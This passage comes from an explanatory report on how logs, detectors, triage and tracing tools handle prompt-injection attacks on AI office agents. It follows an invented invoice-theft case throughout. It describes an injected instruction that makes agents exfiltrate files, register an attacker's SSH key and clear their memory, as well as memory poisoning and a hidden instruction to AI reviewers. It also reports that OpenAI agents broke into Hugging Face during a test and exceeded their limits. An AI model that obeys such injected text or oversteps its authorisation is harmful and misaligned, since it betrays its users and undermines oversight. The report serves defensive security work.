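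Fivetran's connector can fetch only the last 30 days of these logs. Maria's firm could still have copied the relevant entries if it had started when the supplier rang, three weeks after the theft, but not if it had started after five weeks.

Companies that build their own agents need to check what their model provider records. Those that use Claude typically send requests through the Claude Platform. As of August 2026, Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* lists administrative events for this service, such as creating keys and downloading files, but states that the Compliance API provides no prompts or responses. A company that wants this content has to record it in its own application.

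OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give applications standard names for the data they record. According to a history of the conventions by the database vendor Greptime (2026), early versions created a separate event for every message, which made long conversations hard to search. Version 1.37 replaced these events with separate fields for the system instructions, the messages sent to the model and the messages it returned. Later versions added details of tool calls, MCP and document retrieval.

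An OpenTelemetry example from April 2026 shows a user's question, the model's tool call and the tool's result together in the field for messages sent to the model. An application that records this field would capture the malicious email when it reached the model, even if the mail tool kept no record. It would probably capture the email several times, because the application resends the earlier conversation with each model call. But this field, like other content under the conventions, is off by default.

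Products can also use OpenTelemetry's protocol without using these names. Cowork calls its event for a finished tool "tool_result", while the conventions call the operation "execute_tool", so an alert rule written for one would need changing to work on the other. The conventions have also moved, and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says nobody maintains the old page any more.

The table below compares these records. Dates refer to the documentation.

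| Record | Prompts | Retrieved documents | Tool inputs | Tool results | Default setting | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork event stream (Nov 2026) | Optional; never for web or phone sessions | Connected folders; file paths optional | Optional, shortened | Metadata such as size and success | No export until an administrator enters an address; then metadata only | Customer decides |
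| Cowork transcripts (Nov 2026) | Yes | Text returned by tools | Yes, first 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests more | Text only, with the same limit | On-device sessions: only after the customer enables the Compliance API | On-device: six years unless customer settings shorten or extend this; cloud: no default period |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log (Feb 2026) | Identifiers only | Identifiers, names and labels | Plugin names | Success or failure of access to each resource | On if auditing is on | 180 days for non-Microsoft AI apps; no figure for Copilot |
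| ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs (Dec 2025; connector guide undated) | Log of conversation messages | Not specified in the list of logs | Not specified; separate logs for Codex, apps and custom agents | Not specified | Customer fetches the files | Last 30 days through Fivetran |
| Claude Platform through the Compliance API (Aug 2026) | No | File events only | No | No | Customer arranges access with Anthropic | Not specified |
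| OpenTelemetry conventions (Apr 2026) | Optional | Optional, within the messages | Optional | Optional, within the messages | Content off | Customer decides |

### What each kind of log could answer about the invoice attack

Suppose the firm must investigate after the supplier's call and has only one of four kinds of log. The first records tool names, times and outcomes. The second adds references to the files and emails the assistant opened, as Copilot's audit log does. The third records prompts and tool inputs but not tool results, as Cowork's stream does with content capture on. The fourth is a full-text transcript.

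| Question | Tool metadata | Metadata with file references | Prompts and tool inputs | Full transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the assistant send a message? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which file did it open? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who received the file? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did Maria ask the assistant to send it? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Which email redirected the assistant? | No | One of two | One of two | Yes |
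| What did the hidden text say? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Which suppliers' details did the file contain at the time? | No | No | No | Yes |
| What did the recipient do with the file? | No | No | No | No |

The mail server and Maria's inbox could fill some of these gaps. The spreadsheet would also still exist, although somebody might have edited it since the theft.

With the prompts and tool inputs, the firm could block the "records" address and warn its suppliers. It would know that the assistant had sent the file without a request from Maria, but not whether the cause was an injection, a mistake by the model, or something else. The firm would need the text that the assistant read at 09:14:09 to determine the cause and to search other inboxes for the same instruction.

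## Why is even a complete log a poor alarm?

Even if a company kept a full transcript of every agent session, an alarm would have to pick the attacked session out of thousands of harmless ones, often within seconds. The attacked session may also contain no step that is suspicious in itself.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

At a hypothetical large company, AI agents run 100,000 sessions a day, and prompt injections redirect 10 of them. The company's detector flags 90% of the attacked sessions and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

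On an average day, this detector flags 9 attacked sessions and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only 0.9% of its alerts are real. The general formula is:

share of alerts that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the share of sessions under attack (0.0001), *d* is the share of attacks the detector catches (0.9), and *f* is the false-positive rate (0.01).

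Raising the detection rate *d* hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 10 attacks, only 1% of its alerts would be real. The false-positive rate matters far more, because there are about 10,000 harmless sessions for each attacked one. For half of the alerts to be real, a detector that catches 9 of the 10 attacks could flag only 9 harmless sessions a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%.

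A company can't measure *p* directly, because it can count only the attacks it finds. But even under the much more pessimistic assumption of 100 attacked sessions a day, only about 8% of the alerts would be real.

Published test results can hide this problem. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for detecting rogue agents, applies the same formula to a language model that judges agents' behaviour. The judge catches 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others. *StepShield* concludes that 60% of the judge's alerts would be real "even at realistic base rates", but it assumes that 8.1% of runs are rogue, or about one in twelve. If one run in 10,000 were rogue, fewer than 0.2% of the judge's alerts would be real. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) objects more generally that benchmarks contain far more attacks than real use does, so their scores are a poor guide to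 how many alerts will be worth reading.

The number of false alarms also depends on how many checks the detector makes in each session. Maria's session in the invoice example had five tool calls. If a detector checks each call separately and wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, the chance of at least one false alarm in five independent checks is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The company would then have about 5,000 false alerts a day instead of 1,000. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a detector splits a 2,000-word document into 402 overlapping passages. A 1% false alarm rate for each passage becomes 98% for the whole document.

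*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) measured this effect with an alarm for tool calls that leak information, set to go off on about 5% of harmless calls. In tests with one model, it went off at least once in 59% of the sessions in which the agent refused to leak anything. During development, the researchers tried a stricter setting that raised an alarm in only about 5% of harmless sessions, but it caught about a third of the leaking sessions before the first leak.

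### How many alerts people can review

Security operations centres (SOCs) are the teams that handle alerts. The SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a sponsored paper, calculates that spending ten minutes on each of 4,500 daily alerts would take nearly 94 full-time analysts working without breaks. By the same arithmetic, the invented company would need 21 analysts to find its nine attacks.

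Ten minutes may be too little time for an investigation. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) describes a survey of 250 security staff in which a thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average. At that pace, the company would need 158 analysts.

Security teams leave many alerts uninvestigated. Kohgadai's survey puts the average at 28%. Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), which reports research with the analyst firm Omdia, puts it at nearly half, and a Vectra AI survey covered by Techzine found 63%. The surveys presumably differ in what they count as investigating an alert. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports an average of 4,330 alerts a day, seven staff and 37% of alerts investigated. A single team with those figures would have about two minutes for each alert it investigated.

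These figures come from companies that sell security products, or from research those companies sponsored, and the companies have a reason to describe the problem as severe. The figures also cover security alerts in general. Insider-risk alerts are a closer parallel to a misused agent, since they concern a genuine account doing something its owner may not be entitled to do. Up to 38% of insider-risk alerts go uninvestigated each week, according to an IDC survey reported by Microsoft.

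The best figures on alerts about agents come from AI companies that monitor their own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them. These monitors are much stricter than the invented detector, flagging only one or two transcripts per thousand, yet people still read only one in 2,000 of those flagged. At OpenAI, 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding sessions went forward for review. These companies build the agents and have unusually good access to their records, so an ordinary customer is unlikely to do better by hand.

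The number of reviewers often determines how sensitive the detector can be. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* recommends choosing the false-positive rate based on review capacity. If the invented company can review 50 sessions a day, it can flag about 0.05% of its sessions, and it has to accept whatever share of attacks the detector catches at that setting.

A company could also reduce the number of sessions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alerts or approvals exceed that limit, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. This keeps reviews meaningful, but few companies will want their agents to wait for the security team, since they bought the agents to save time.

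### The time between the first sign and the harm

Even a correct alert is useless for prevention if it arrives after the harm. It can help only if:

export time + analysis time + response time < time from the first distinguishing step to the harm

Export time is how long an event takes to reach whoever checks it. The first distinguishing step is the earliest step at which the detector could tell the attack from normal work, so the right-hand side depends on the detector. In the invoice attack, a detector that recognised the hidden text would have had ten seconds. One that detected the attack only when the assistant opened the supplier file would have had five seconds. One that relied on the outgoing message would have had no time.

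Maria's session is invented, but its pace is realistic. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) includes part of a log from GPT-Researcher, an agent that writes research reports. The agent had a research plan ten seconds after receiving a question and was reading a web page ten seconds after that.

Large vendors' audit feeds are slower than this. The delays in the table come from the vendors' own documentation: Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, Google's *Data retention and lag times*, Microsoft's *Search the audit log* (a version from about 2024) and a December 2025 update from OpenAI.

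| Feed | Documented delay | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activity feed | Up to 1 minute | Contains metadata only |
| Google logs for Gemini, Gmail and Drive | A couple of minutes | Some events arrive later, and in rare cases never |
| OpenAI compliance logs | "Minutes-level" | No exact figure |
| Google logs of apps' access to accounts | Up to a few hours | As for the other Google logs |
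| Microsoft audit log for email, files and Teams | Typically 60 to 90 minutes | No guaranteed time |

The customer can add to these delays. According to Anthropic's guide, software can fetch everything since the last event it received, which is quicker, or fetch a fixed period on a schedule. A company that fetches events once an hour could wait an hour for an event that was available within a minute. Fetching by period also misses any event that enters the feed after its period has been collected, so Anthropic recommends overlapping the periods or checking older ones again.

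In Kohgadai's survey, it took 55 minutes on average for someone to pick up an alert and another 75 to investigate it. Adding Microsoft's typical minimum of 60 minutes for export brings the total to more than three hours.

Automated analysis is much faster but can still take minutes. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that reviews business accounts for signs of compromise. The agent took 175 seconds per review on average, mostly because it ran its tool calls one at a time. With Anthropic's one-minute feed, a similar reviewer would finish about four minutes after the event. According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of its end.

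Conventional intrusions often leave more time. Kohgadai cites CrowdStrike's figures for breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another. The average was 29 minutes, but the fastest intruder took 27 seconds.

A simple rule applied to a live event stream could be fast enough. The final stage of the system that reviews business accounts applies rules and a basic statistical model to the evidence in 21 milliseconds. But to save Maria's file, the rule would also have to stop the session automatically, because nobody could read an alert and respond in ten seconds. With a 1% false-positive rate, it would stop the invented company's agents during about 1,000 harmless tasks a day.

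Slower alerts still have some value, because one attack can cause several harms at different times. Maria's supplier file left the firm within ten seconds, but the forged payment request came up to three weeks later. An alert after three hours would have been too late to stop the file from leaving, but it would have let Maria warn her suppliers before any of them paid a thief. An alarm that takes minutes could also interrupt attacks that last for hours, like those mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's report.

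### Attacks spread over several steps or sessions

Maria's assistant searches mail, reads messages, opens spreadsheets and sends emails every day. A detector that examines one call at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. It has to consider the sequence, but even opening a file and then emailing it is common in an office.

The relevant steps may also be in different sessions. Many agents have a memory (notes that carry over from one session to the next) or a knowledge base of documents they can search. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in either one to influence a later session.

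Suppose Maria's assistant reads the Brightwater email on Monday and, instead of sending anything, saves a note that the supplier file goes to the "records" address with each weekly summary. When Maria asks for the summary on Friday, the assistant finds the note and sends the file. The hostile email appears only in Monday's log and the theft only in Friday's. The note that connects them looks like one of Maria's own preferences.

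To connect the two sessions, a detector needs a record of which session wrote each note and what the agent had read by then. Without that record, the invented company would have to search several hundred thousand sessions from the same week. Cai and colleagues point out that the planting sometimes happens outside the agent, for instance when an attacker edits a document in the knowledge base. Even a complete log of the agent's activity would then contain only the second half of the attack.

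Watching how agents use their memories produces many false alarms. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector that flags a session if the agent recalls something from memory before sending a message. An earlier version of the work had measured false alarms only in sessions where an agent had resisted a poisoning attempt. The new study used 4,160 harmless sessions with 13 models, and the detector flagged 41% of them. A single recall before sending was enough to set it off, but that is also a normal use of memory, as when an assistant looks up a client's preferred email address before writing to them.

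### The same action for two different people

Some attacks would be hard for a detector to recognise even with unlimited time and the whole history. The log records what the agent did, but whether those actions were an injection attack depends on whose instruction the agent followed. The next table shows two invented sessions that end in the same tool call.

| | Requested | Injected |
|---|---|---|
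| Maria's request | Summarise this week's invoices and send the supplier file to our new bookkeeper, kim@dale-books.example | Summarise this week's invoices |
| Text in a supplier's email | An invoice | An invoice, and a hidden instruction to send the supplier file to kim@dale-books.example |
| Tool call | send_mail; to kim@dale-books.example; attachment supplier-accounts.xlsx | send_mail; to kim@dale-books.example; attachment supplier-accounts.xlsx |

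A rule that examines only the call must allow both or block both. A detector that also compares the call with Maria's request could distinguish them, which is a good reason to log prompts.

But people often give agents vaguer requests. Suppose Maria writes, "Deal with this week's supplier emails." She has authorised the assistant to act on what strangers have written. She would want it to send a supplier a copy of that supplier's last statement if asked, but not every other supplier's bank details. In both cases the log shows her request, an email asking for a document and the assistant sending it. It doesn't show which of the two Maria would have allowed, because she never wrote that down.

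The log may not establish what caused the call either. It shows that both Maria's words and the supplier's reached the model before the call, but not which of them led to it.

Security teams know a milder form of this problem. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes "benign triggers", alerts in which a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity turns out to be legitimate. An analyst can dismiss such an alert only after checking the local circumstances. For an agent's email, that may mean calling Maria to ask whether she wanted it sent. This works well for one alert, but the invented company would have to make about 1,000 such calls a day.

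### Does automated triage solve the problem?

AI systems can do triage, the repetitive first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to pass on, at any hour. In Kohgadai's survey, teams that use AI reported that it had cut investigation time by about a third on average. A reduction of that size would lower the invented company's need from 158 analysts to about 105.

Larger cuts in the number of alerts people review require software that closes alerts by itself. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a system that sorted 10,453 findings about agents by severity and passed 243 of them to people, a 43-fold reduction. Those findings were about malfunctions, though, and a malfunctioning agent does not try to look harmless the way an attacker might.

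Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of records from a simulated company and had AI agents triage 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. The agents could search the surrounding records before deciding whether to close an alert. Five common designs wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The researchers then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third decides, with a higher standard of evidence for closing an alert. This system wrongly closed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to people.

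This is a strong result for automated triage. The figures imply that the new system wrongly passed on only about 1% of the harmless alerts. If it did equally well with the invented company's alerts, analysts would receive about 21 a day, nine of them real. One person could review that many at ten minutes each.

However, prompt injection would probably be harder to sort than the attacks in the test. There, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule produced any of the sample's harmless alerts. An office assistant's harmless emails would not separate so neatly from those caused by an injection. The five simpler designs also tended to treat a search that found no related activity as a reason to close an alert. After such a search, four of them closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. If an attacker poisoned an assistant's memory days before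 a theft, a search of the hours around the theft could easily find nothing.

Triage also happens after the detector raises an alert, so it can't catch attacks the detector missed, and it adds to the analysis time. If the log doesn't record what Maria intended or permitted, a triage agent has to guess or ask her. The agent also has to read the attacker's text to judge the session, and that text could be written to mislead it too.

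In Kohgadai's survey, 57% of the teams using AI still require a person to review every verdict before closing an alert, which preserves much of the original workload. Only 43% let AI carry out any response by itself, mostly low-risk actions. Dropping the human check would save more time, but a wrongly closed alert may never get a second look. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026) reports that 79% of security operations centres use AI tools, while only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. It also warns about analysts who accept a confident, well-formatted answer without checking it.

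## What can investigators reconstruct afterwards?

With the right records, an investigator can often find the text that redirected an agent and list the actions that followed. One recent tool located the exact injection point in 94% of test attacks. But in each test it started from an action already known to be harmful, and it had fuller logs than many products keep.

### Why it is easier to work backwards

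The invented company's detector had to find 10 attacked sessions among 100,000. An investigator usually starts with one harmful event, so false alarms matter much less. According to *TracLLM* (2025), which traces the text behind a model's wrong answers, a user may report such an event, a fact-checking system or attack detector may flag it, or developers may find it during testing. In Maria's case, a supplier rang her.

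An investigator can also use slower, more accurate methods, while a check on a live agent typically has to finish within a few seconds (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *AttnTrace*).

Afterwards, investigators can also check records from other systems, such as the mail server's logs and the emails in Maria's inbox. The supplier could give them the forged payment request, which would show which of the stolen details the thief used.

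Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured the value of hindsight, although they studied honest mistakes, not attacks. They collected 62 failed runs by agents doing office work for a simulated online shop. In one test, a reviewing model saw the whole run and was told that it had failed. The model could replace one action, and the original agent then continued from that point. In the other, the model followed the run as it unfolded, without knowing whether the run would fail, and could replace one action just before an irreversible step, such as a refund.

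Four models took both tests. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 percentage points with hindsight and 30.6 points live. The other three models showed no clear difference. However, when working live, the models interrupted between 1 and 8 of 25 successful runs that the researchers had mixed in, a mistake that a reviewer who already knows a run failed can't make.

Even with hindsight, reviewing models were not very consistent. When one model reviewed the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Investigators who ask an AI system what went wrong should therefore ask more than once and check the answers against the log.

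### AgentTracer: following actions back to their source

Yao and colleagues designed AgentTracer for logs in which an attacker's actions are mixed with the user's. It takes a log and a harmful tool call, and works in four steps:

1. **Cut the log.** AgentTracer finds the harmful call and keeps only the entries between it and the nearest earlier user request. It also drops tool calls that failed.
2. **Link the calls.** Many agents write out some reasoning before each call. A language model reads this reasoning and extracts what each decision was based on, so that AgentTracer can link the call to a particular web page, email or file, or to the user's request.
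3. **Compare the calls with the request.** AgentTracer works out what the user authorised and checks each call's action, target and constraints. A call that fits no authorised step counts as intent drift.
4. **Trace back.** Starting at the harmful call, AgentTracer follows the drifting calls backwards. If the trail ends at outside material, it reports that material as the source and the log line where it arrived as the injection point. If the trail ends anywhere else, it does not classify the event as an injection.

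The comparison in step 3 is difficult because people leave much unsaid. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks an AI agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The request doesn't mention opening the file, but the agent has to open it to summarise it. AgentTracer therefore has a list of supporting actions for each of 11 kinds of operation, so opening the file would pass. Sending the summary to someone else would fail on the target, and sending it when the total was only $800,000 would fail on a constraint.

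Some requests give a document limited authority. "Pay the bill in bill.txt" lets the file supply the payee and the amount, but not add new tasks. This limit would help less with Maria's vaguer request, "Deal with this week's supplier emails", because she wants the AI to take its tasks from the emails.

The main example in the paper begins with a user who asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a malicious instruction. The agent does what the user asked, but in between it also makes four other calls:

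- `git_add_ssh_key`, which registers an attacker's SSH key, a credential for logging in without a password
- `get_received_emails`
- `verify_github_account`
- `clear_working_memory`

Suppose an auditor notices only that the agent cleared its working memory, which did not erase the log. Neither downloading nor uploading a file requires this, so the call's action does not fit the user's request. AgentTracer cuts the log back to that request and follows the calls that depart from it, from the memory clearing to the new SSH key and then to the release page. The auditor can now revoke the key and check what has happened in the repository since.

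A tool that only followed data from one call to the next would have found less. The calls that read the emails and cleared the memory had no inputs, so nothing in them refers to the key or to the web page.

The main test mixed 300 successful attacks from each of two collections with five months of ordinary logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. On average, AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 94.17% of the attacks. Of the calls it attributed to the attacker, 93.56% were the attacker's (its path precision). It recovered about 90% of the attacker's calls.

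The researchers also compared several tools on 100 attacks. AgentTracer found 94% of the injection points, and the best of the other tracing tools found 76%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, working from the raw log, found 70% but recovered less than half of the attacker's calls. The researchers had to rebuild some of the other tools from published descriptions, which may have put those tools at a disadvantage.

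Background calls outnumbered the calls in an attack by about 3,000 to one, but they were probably less of an obstacle than one might expect from that ratio, because AgentTracer discards nearly all of them once it has found the harmful call. The same method would work poorly as an alarm, with no harmful call to start from. In 100 logs without injections, it labelled 38 of 394 links between calls and their sources as drift. The researchers judged that the agent had really departed from the request in 25 of these cases and that the other 13 labels were errors. Such labels cause few problems in an investigation because they rarely form a trail from outside text to the known harm.

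AgentTracer's results depend on three assumptions. The first is that the log includes the agent's reasoning, which Claude Cowork's transcripts, for example, leave out. Linking calls by their order in time instead of by reasoning lowered accuracy from 91% to 74%. Written reasoning may also misrepresent how the model reached its decision, so AgentTracer uses it only where it matches a call the agent made.

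The second assumption is that nobody has altered the log or the user's request. The third is that someone has noticed the harm and that it involved a tool call. AgentTracer does not cover attacks that change only an answer. It also can't follow malicious code that acts without further tool calls, as in the more dangerous variant of Clawsights. An investigator would need the computer's own records to trace what that code did.

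Memory poisoning requires an extra step, because AgentTracer stops at the nearest user request. If Maria's assistant had saved the attacker's instruction on Monday and acted on it on Friday, the trace would end at the saved note. Yao and colleagues propose finding the call that wrote the note and running the trace again from there. In a trial of 45 attacks that spanned sessions, this method located more than 85% of the injection points, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

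### AttnTrace: finding the text behind an answer

AttnTrace starts from a model's output instead of a tool call. It can therefore investigate an attack that changed only an answer.

It uses the model's attention weights. As a language model processes text, it calculates how strongly each earlier token should influence its representation of the current one. If the tokens of an answer give high weights to a particular passage, that passage probably influenced the answer. AttnTrace turns this into a ranking as follows:

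1. Split everything the model read into passages of, for example, 100 words.
2. Pick 40% of the passages at random, and give them to the model together with the original request and the suspicious answer.
3. For each passage, find the five tokens that receive the most attention from the answer, and average their weights.
4. Repeat this with 30 random selections, average each passage's scores, and report the five passages with the highest averages.

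If *e*₁ to *e*₃₀ are a passage's scores in the 30 selections, with a zero whenever the selection leaves it out, then:

final score = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₃₀) / 30

AttnTrace uses only five tokens per passage because attention tends to collect on a few tokens, such as full stops, and the rest are mostly noise. It also uses random selections of passages, which helps when an attacker has planted several with the same aim. The model divides its attention among the planted passages, so each looks less important, and a smaller selection contains fewer of them.

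Wang and colleagues tested AttnTrace on questions with about 11,000 words of background text, in which they had inserted the same malicious instruction five times. Of the passages AttnTrace reported, 99% were malicious, and it found 81% of the malicious passages. *TracLLM*'s method, which removes passages in many combinations and measures how the probability of the answer changes, was almost as accurate, at 94% and 77%. But it took about 400 seconds per answer, compared with 22 for AttnTrace. In another test, with planted false documents instead of instructions, AttnTrace scored 95% on both measures, compared with 80% for *TracLLM*'s method.

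Reading attention weights requires access to the inside of the model, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The researchers therefore ran AttnTrace on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to investigate answers by other models. For answers by GPT-5, it found 92% of the malicious passages, almost the same share as for Llama's own answers. When the researchers removed the five reported passages, the attack's success rate against GPT-5 fell from 60% to zero, so the small model had evidently identified text that influenced the larger one. However, the planted text was an explicit command to give a particular wrong answer. A subtler passage, such as the EchoLeak email, which read like advice to a colleague, might influence the two models less similarly.

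Wang and colleagues also tried AttnTrace on a real academic paper. Its authors had hidden an instruction for AI reviewers to praise the paper and leave out its weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's review strongly recommended acceptance. AttnTrace processed the 18,350-word paper in 36 seconds and gave the highest score to the passage that contained the instruction.

An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write text that controls the answer without drawing much of the model's attention. The researchers tried this with full access to the model and failed, because text that produced the desired answer always received noticeably more attention than harmless text. Splitting an instruction into four scattered pieces worked somewhat better, but AttnTrace still found 77% to 87% of the malicious passages. Reporting ten passages instead of five raised this to 88–98%, but more than half of the reported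 passages were then harmless.

AttnTrace always reports its highest-scoring passages, even if no attack took place, so someone has to read them. If Maria's firm used it to investigate the outgoing message, the supplier spreadsheet might also score highly, because the assistant had to refer to it. AttnTrace explains one output at a time and does not connect the steps of a longer attack.

*PromptLocate* (2025) searches more narrowly, for text that a detector recognises as an injected instruction. In one of its tests, an attacker divides an instruction among three product reviews so that a model's summary describes the product as poor quality. Investigators who find those reviews can identify the accounts that posted them. But when Wang and colleagues tried the method on much longer texts, about 93% of the tokens it marked were harmless. The method also isn't designed to find false statements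 that contain no instruction.

### Origin: from the log to the program

Finding the malicious text doesn't always show how it got into the system. Developers need to know which part of their program let it in, and trajectory logs rarely record this. Cai and colleagues explain that developers may not foresee which function calls will matter in a new kind of attack, or may leave out detailed logging because it slows the program down or captures private data. Their tool, Origin, uses the program's source code to recover the missing information.

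In the paper's main example, GPT-Researcher drew on web pages and a collection of documents, and gave a user a report with false information about Nvidia's share price. The analyst had the report, the trajectory log and the source code, and considered three explanations: the model had invented the information, someone had manipulated a web page, or someone had planted a false document in the collection. The analyst could rule out the first two from the log. But the log did not record which function call had loaded the false document, and the collection could contain hundreds of files.

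An analysis of the source code found 1,895 function calls that could have brought in untrusted content. The analyst used the log to exclude parts of the program that had not run, but 1,518 calls remained. Checking each by hand would have taken hours.

Origin groups the program's functions by the kind of information they handle, such as user input, web content, stored documents or prompts for the model. It relies on developers to label some of the functions, which for GPT-Researcher meant 41 of 607. The analyst can then ask which stored information could have reached a prompt and, through the prompt, the final report. For GPT-Researcher, this query narrowed the inspection to about 30% of the data-flow graph. A second query, about particular variables, identified the call that loads documents from the collection.

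An analyst using Origin found the entry point in all eight incidents studied, across five applications, with two or four queries per investigation. The researchers also tested three existing code-analysis tools on the same incidents. Even when given each attack's start and end points, the tools confirmed part or all of the correct path in only one of 24 attempts.

In one of these incidents, an attacker sent a message to Quivr, a chat assistant, which stored it in its chat history. In a later conversation, Quivr retrieved the message and used it to answer another user. The analyst traced each conversation separately and noticed that both used the same database table.

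After finding the right function call, an analyst can identify the malicious document to delete if the program logged the call's inputs. Otherwise, developers can only use Origin to find where to add a log entry, which will help with future incidents.

Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. It excludes agents such as OpenClaw, in which the model chooses each step while running, because the source code can't show which tool the model chose. Maria's assistant also chooses its steps while running, as do many of the agents that worry security teams most. Cai and colleagues found a partial exception in SWE-agent, a coding agent whose model chooses its tools. Origin still succeeded there because the malicious text entered before the model began choosing tools and caused harm after it had finished choosing them.

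### Testing a suspected cause

Tracing gives an investigator a likely cause, which they can test by changing something in the recorded session and seeing whether the harm still occurs. They can take out a suspicious piece of text (a removal test) or return the agent to an earlier step and run it again (a replay test).

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses removal to find influence that leaves no visible trace in the harmful call. In one example, an agent normally runs code after a web search, but a poisoned search result instructs it to send its findings to an outside address first, and it does. The message contains none of the attacker's sentences, so a search for copied text would not connect it to the poisoned page. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, replaces the search result with neutral text and assesses whether the agent would still have sent the message.

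Removal tests can also point to innocent text. Without the spreadsheet in Maria's session, the assistant could not have sent it, but the spreadsheet did not cause the theft. Yao and colleagues give a similar explanation for why such tests are weak at tracing injections. In their comparison, NeuroTaint detected 98% of the attacks but located only 40% of the injection points.

When investigators replay a model's decisions, it may act differently the second time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) therefore repeats each decision many times and measures how often the harm occurs. Repeating an early decision also changes every later one, so several steps may appear to matter. Shah chooses the last step at which a new decision still measurably changes how often the harm occurs. In an example with a customer-service agent, this is the step where the agent decides to grant an attacker a refund, not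 the later step where it issues the money. So far, Shah has checked the method only on simple artificial models with known causes.

This kind of replay would probably fail for an injection as reliable as ShadowLeak's. If the agent steals the data in every replay, no step appears to make a difference. A removal test would still work, because the theft would stop once the hostile email was gone.

Either kind of test needs a comparison in which the investigator changes nothing. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs from a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of them succeeded. An investigator who had changed something at that step might have wrongly credited the change for the success. Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate of these unchanged replays from every result.

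The next table shows what Maria's firm might find if it ran each version of her session ten times. The numbers are invented.

| Change to the session | Runs in which the assistant sends the file |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Remove the email from Harlow Timber | 9 of 10 |
| Remove the spreadsheet | 0 of 10 |
| Remove the email from Brightwater | 0 of 10 |
| Remove only the hidden paragraph | 0 of 10 |

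The last line is the most informative because it changes the session the least. If the unchanged session had produced the theft in only two of ten runs, ten more runs without a theft would be weak evidence that the paragraph was responsible.

*Bridge Evidence* (2026) combines removal and replay in a study of AI search agents. It deletes one document from a search's results, keeps everything before that search identical, and lets the agent continue. The study repeats this for every document and every search to measure how much each document affected the outcome. An investigator could use the same procedure to find a poisoned document among many.

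These tests require a safe copy of the systems the agent uses. The firm can't let the assistant email the bank details again in every test, so it would need a simulated mail server that behaves like the real one. Canale and Soulis built a simulated shop where they could reproduce every earlier result exactly before making a change. Shah also used simulated tools. Few companies are likely to have such a copy of their own systems.

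### What investigators can't recover

Every method described here needs some record of what the agent read. If the log doesn't include the malicious text, investigators may still find it in its original source. But if the source is a shared document that the attacker can edit, the attacker can delete the instruction after it has worked. Investigators would then need an earlier version of the document.

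Web pages are harder to recover because they usually belong to someone else. GPT-Researcher's log, for example, contained links to the pages it had read. An attacker could restore a page to normal after the attack, and an investigator who opened the link a month later would find nothing wrong. A public archive might have a copy, but probably not from the minute when GPT-Researcher read the page.

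Investigators also can't be certain of reproducing the model's original decision. Shah explains that models hosted by a provider can give different outputs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. The computer may round numbers differently depending on how many other requests it is processing. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produced identical outputs. But most companies use hosted models, and the provider may have withdrawn the relevant version before the investigation starts. In that case, a replay can show that an injection often works on a similar model, but not that it caused this particular action.

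Attacks that altered only an answer may never be investigated. AttnTrace can trace a manipulated review or summary, but only after someone suspects it. In Microsoft's scenario, for example, the finance analyst who received a slanted news summary has no missing file, strange email or forged payment request to report. Unless she reads the article herself, she has no reason to doubt the summary.

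## When did logs reveal the attack in recent incidents?

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's security tools had raised an alert about agents taking the same test. Staff investigated the alert and let the test continue. Hugging Face's tools also produced alerts during the break-in, but the company didn't cut the agents off until the third day.

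In every incident in this section, including the intrusion, an AI developer's own agents exceeded their limits during tests. None involved prompt injection or an outside attacker. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak were demonstrations by researchers, so they can't show how long a real victim takes to respond.

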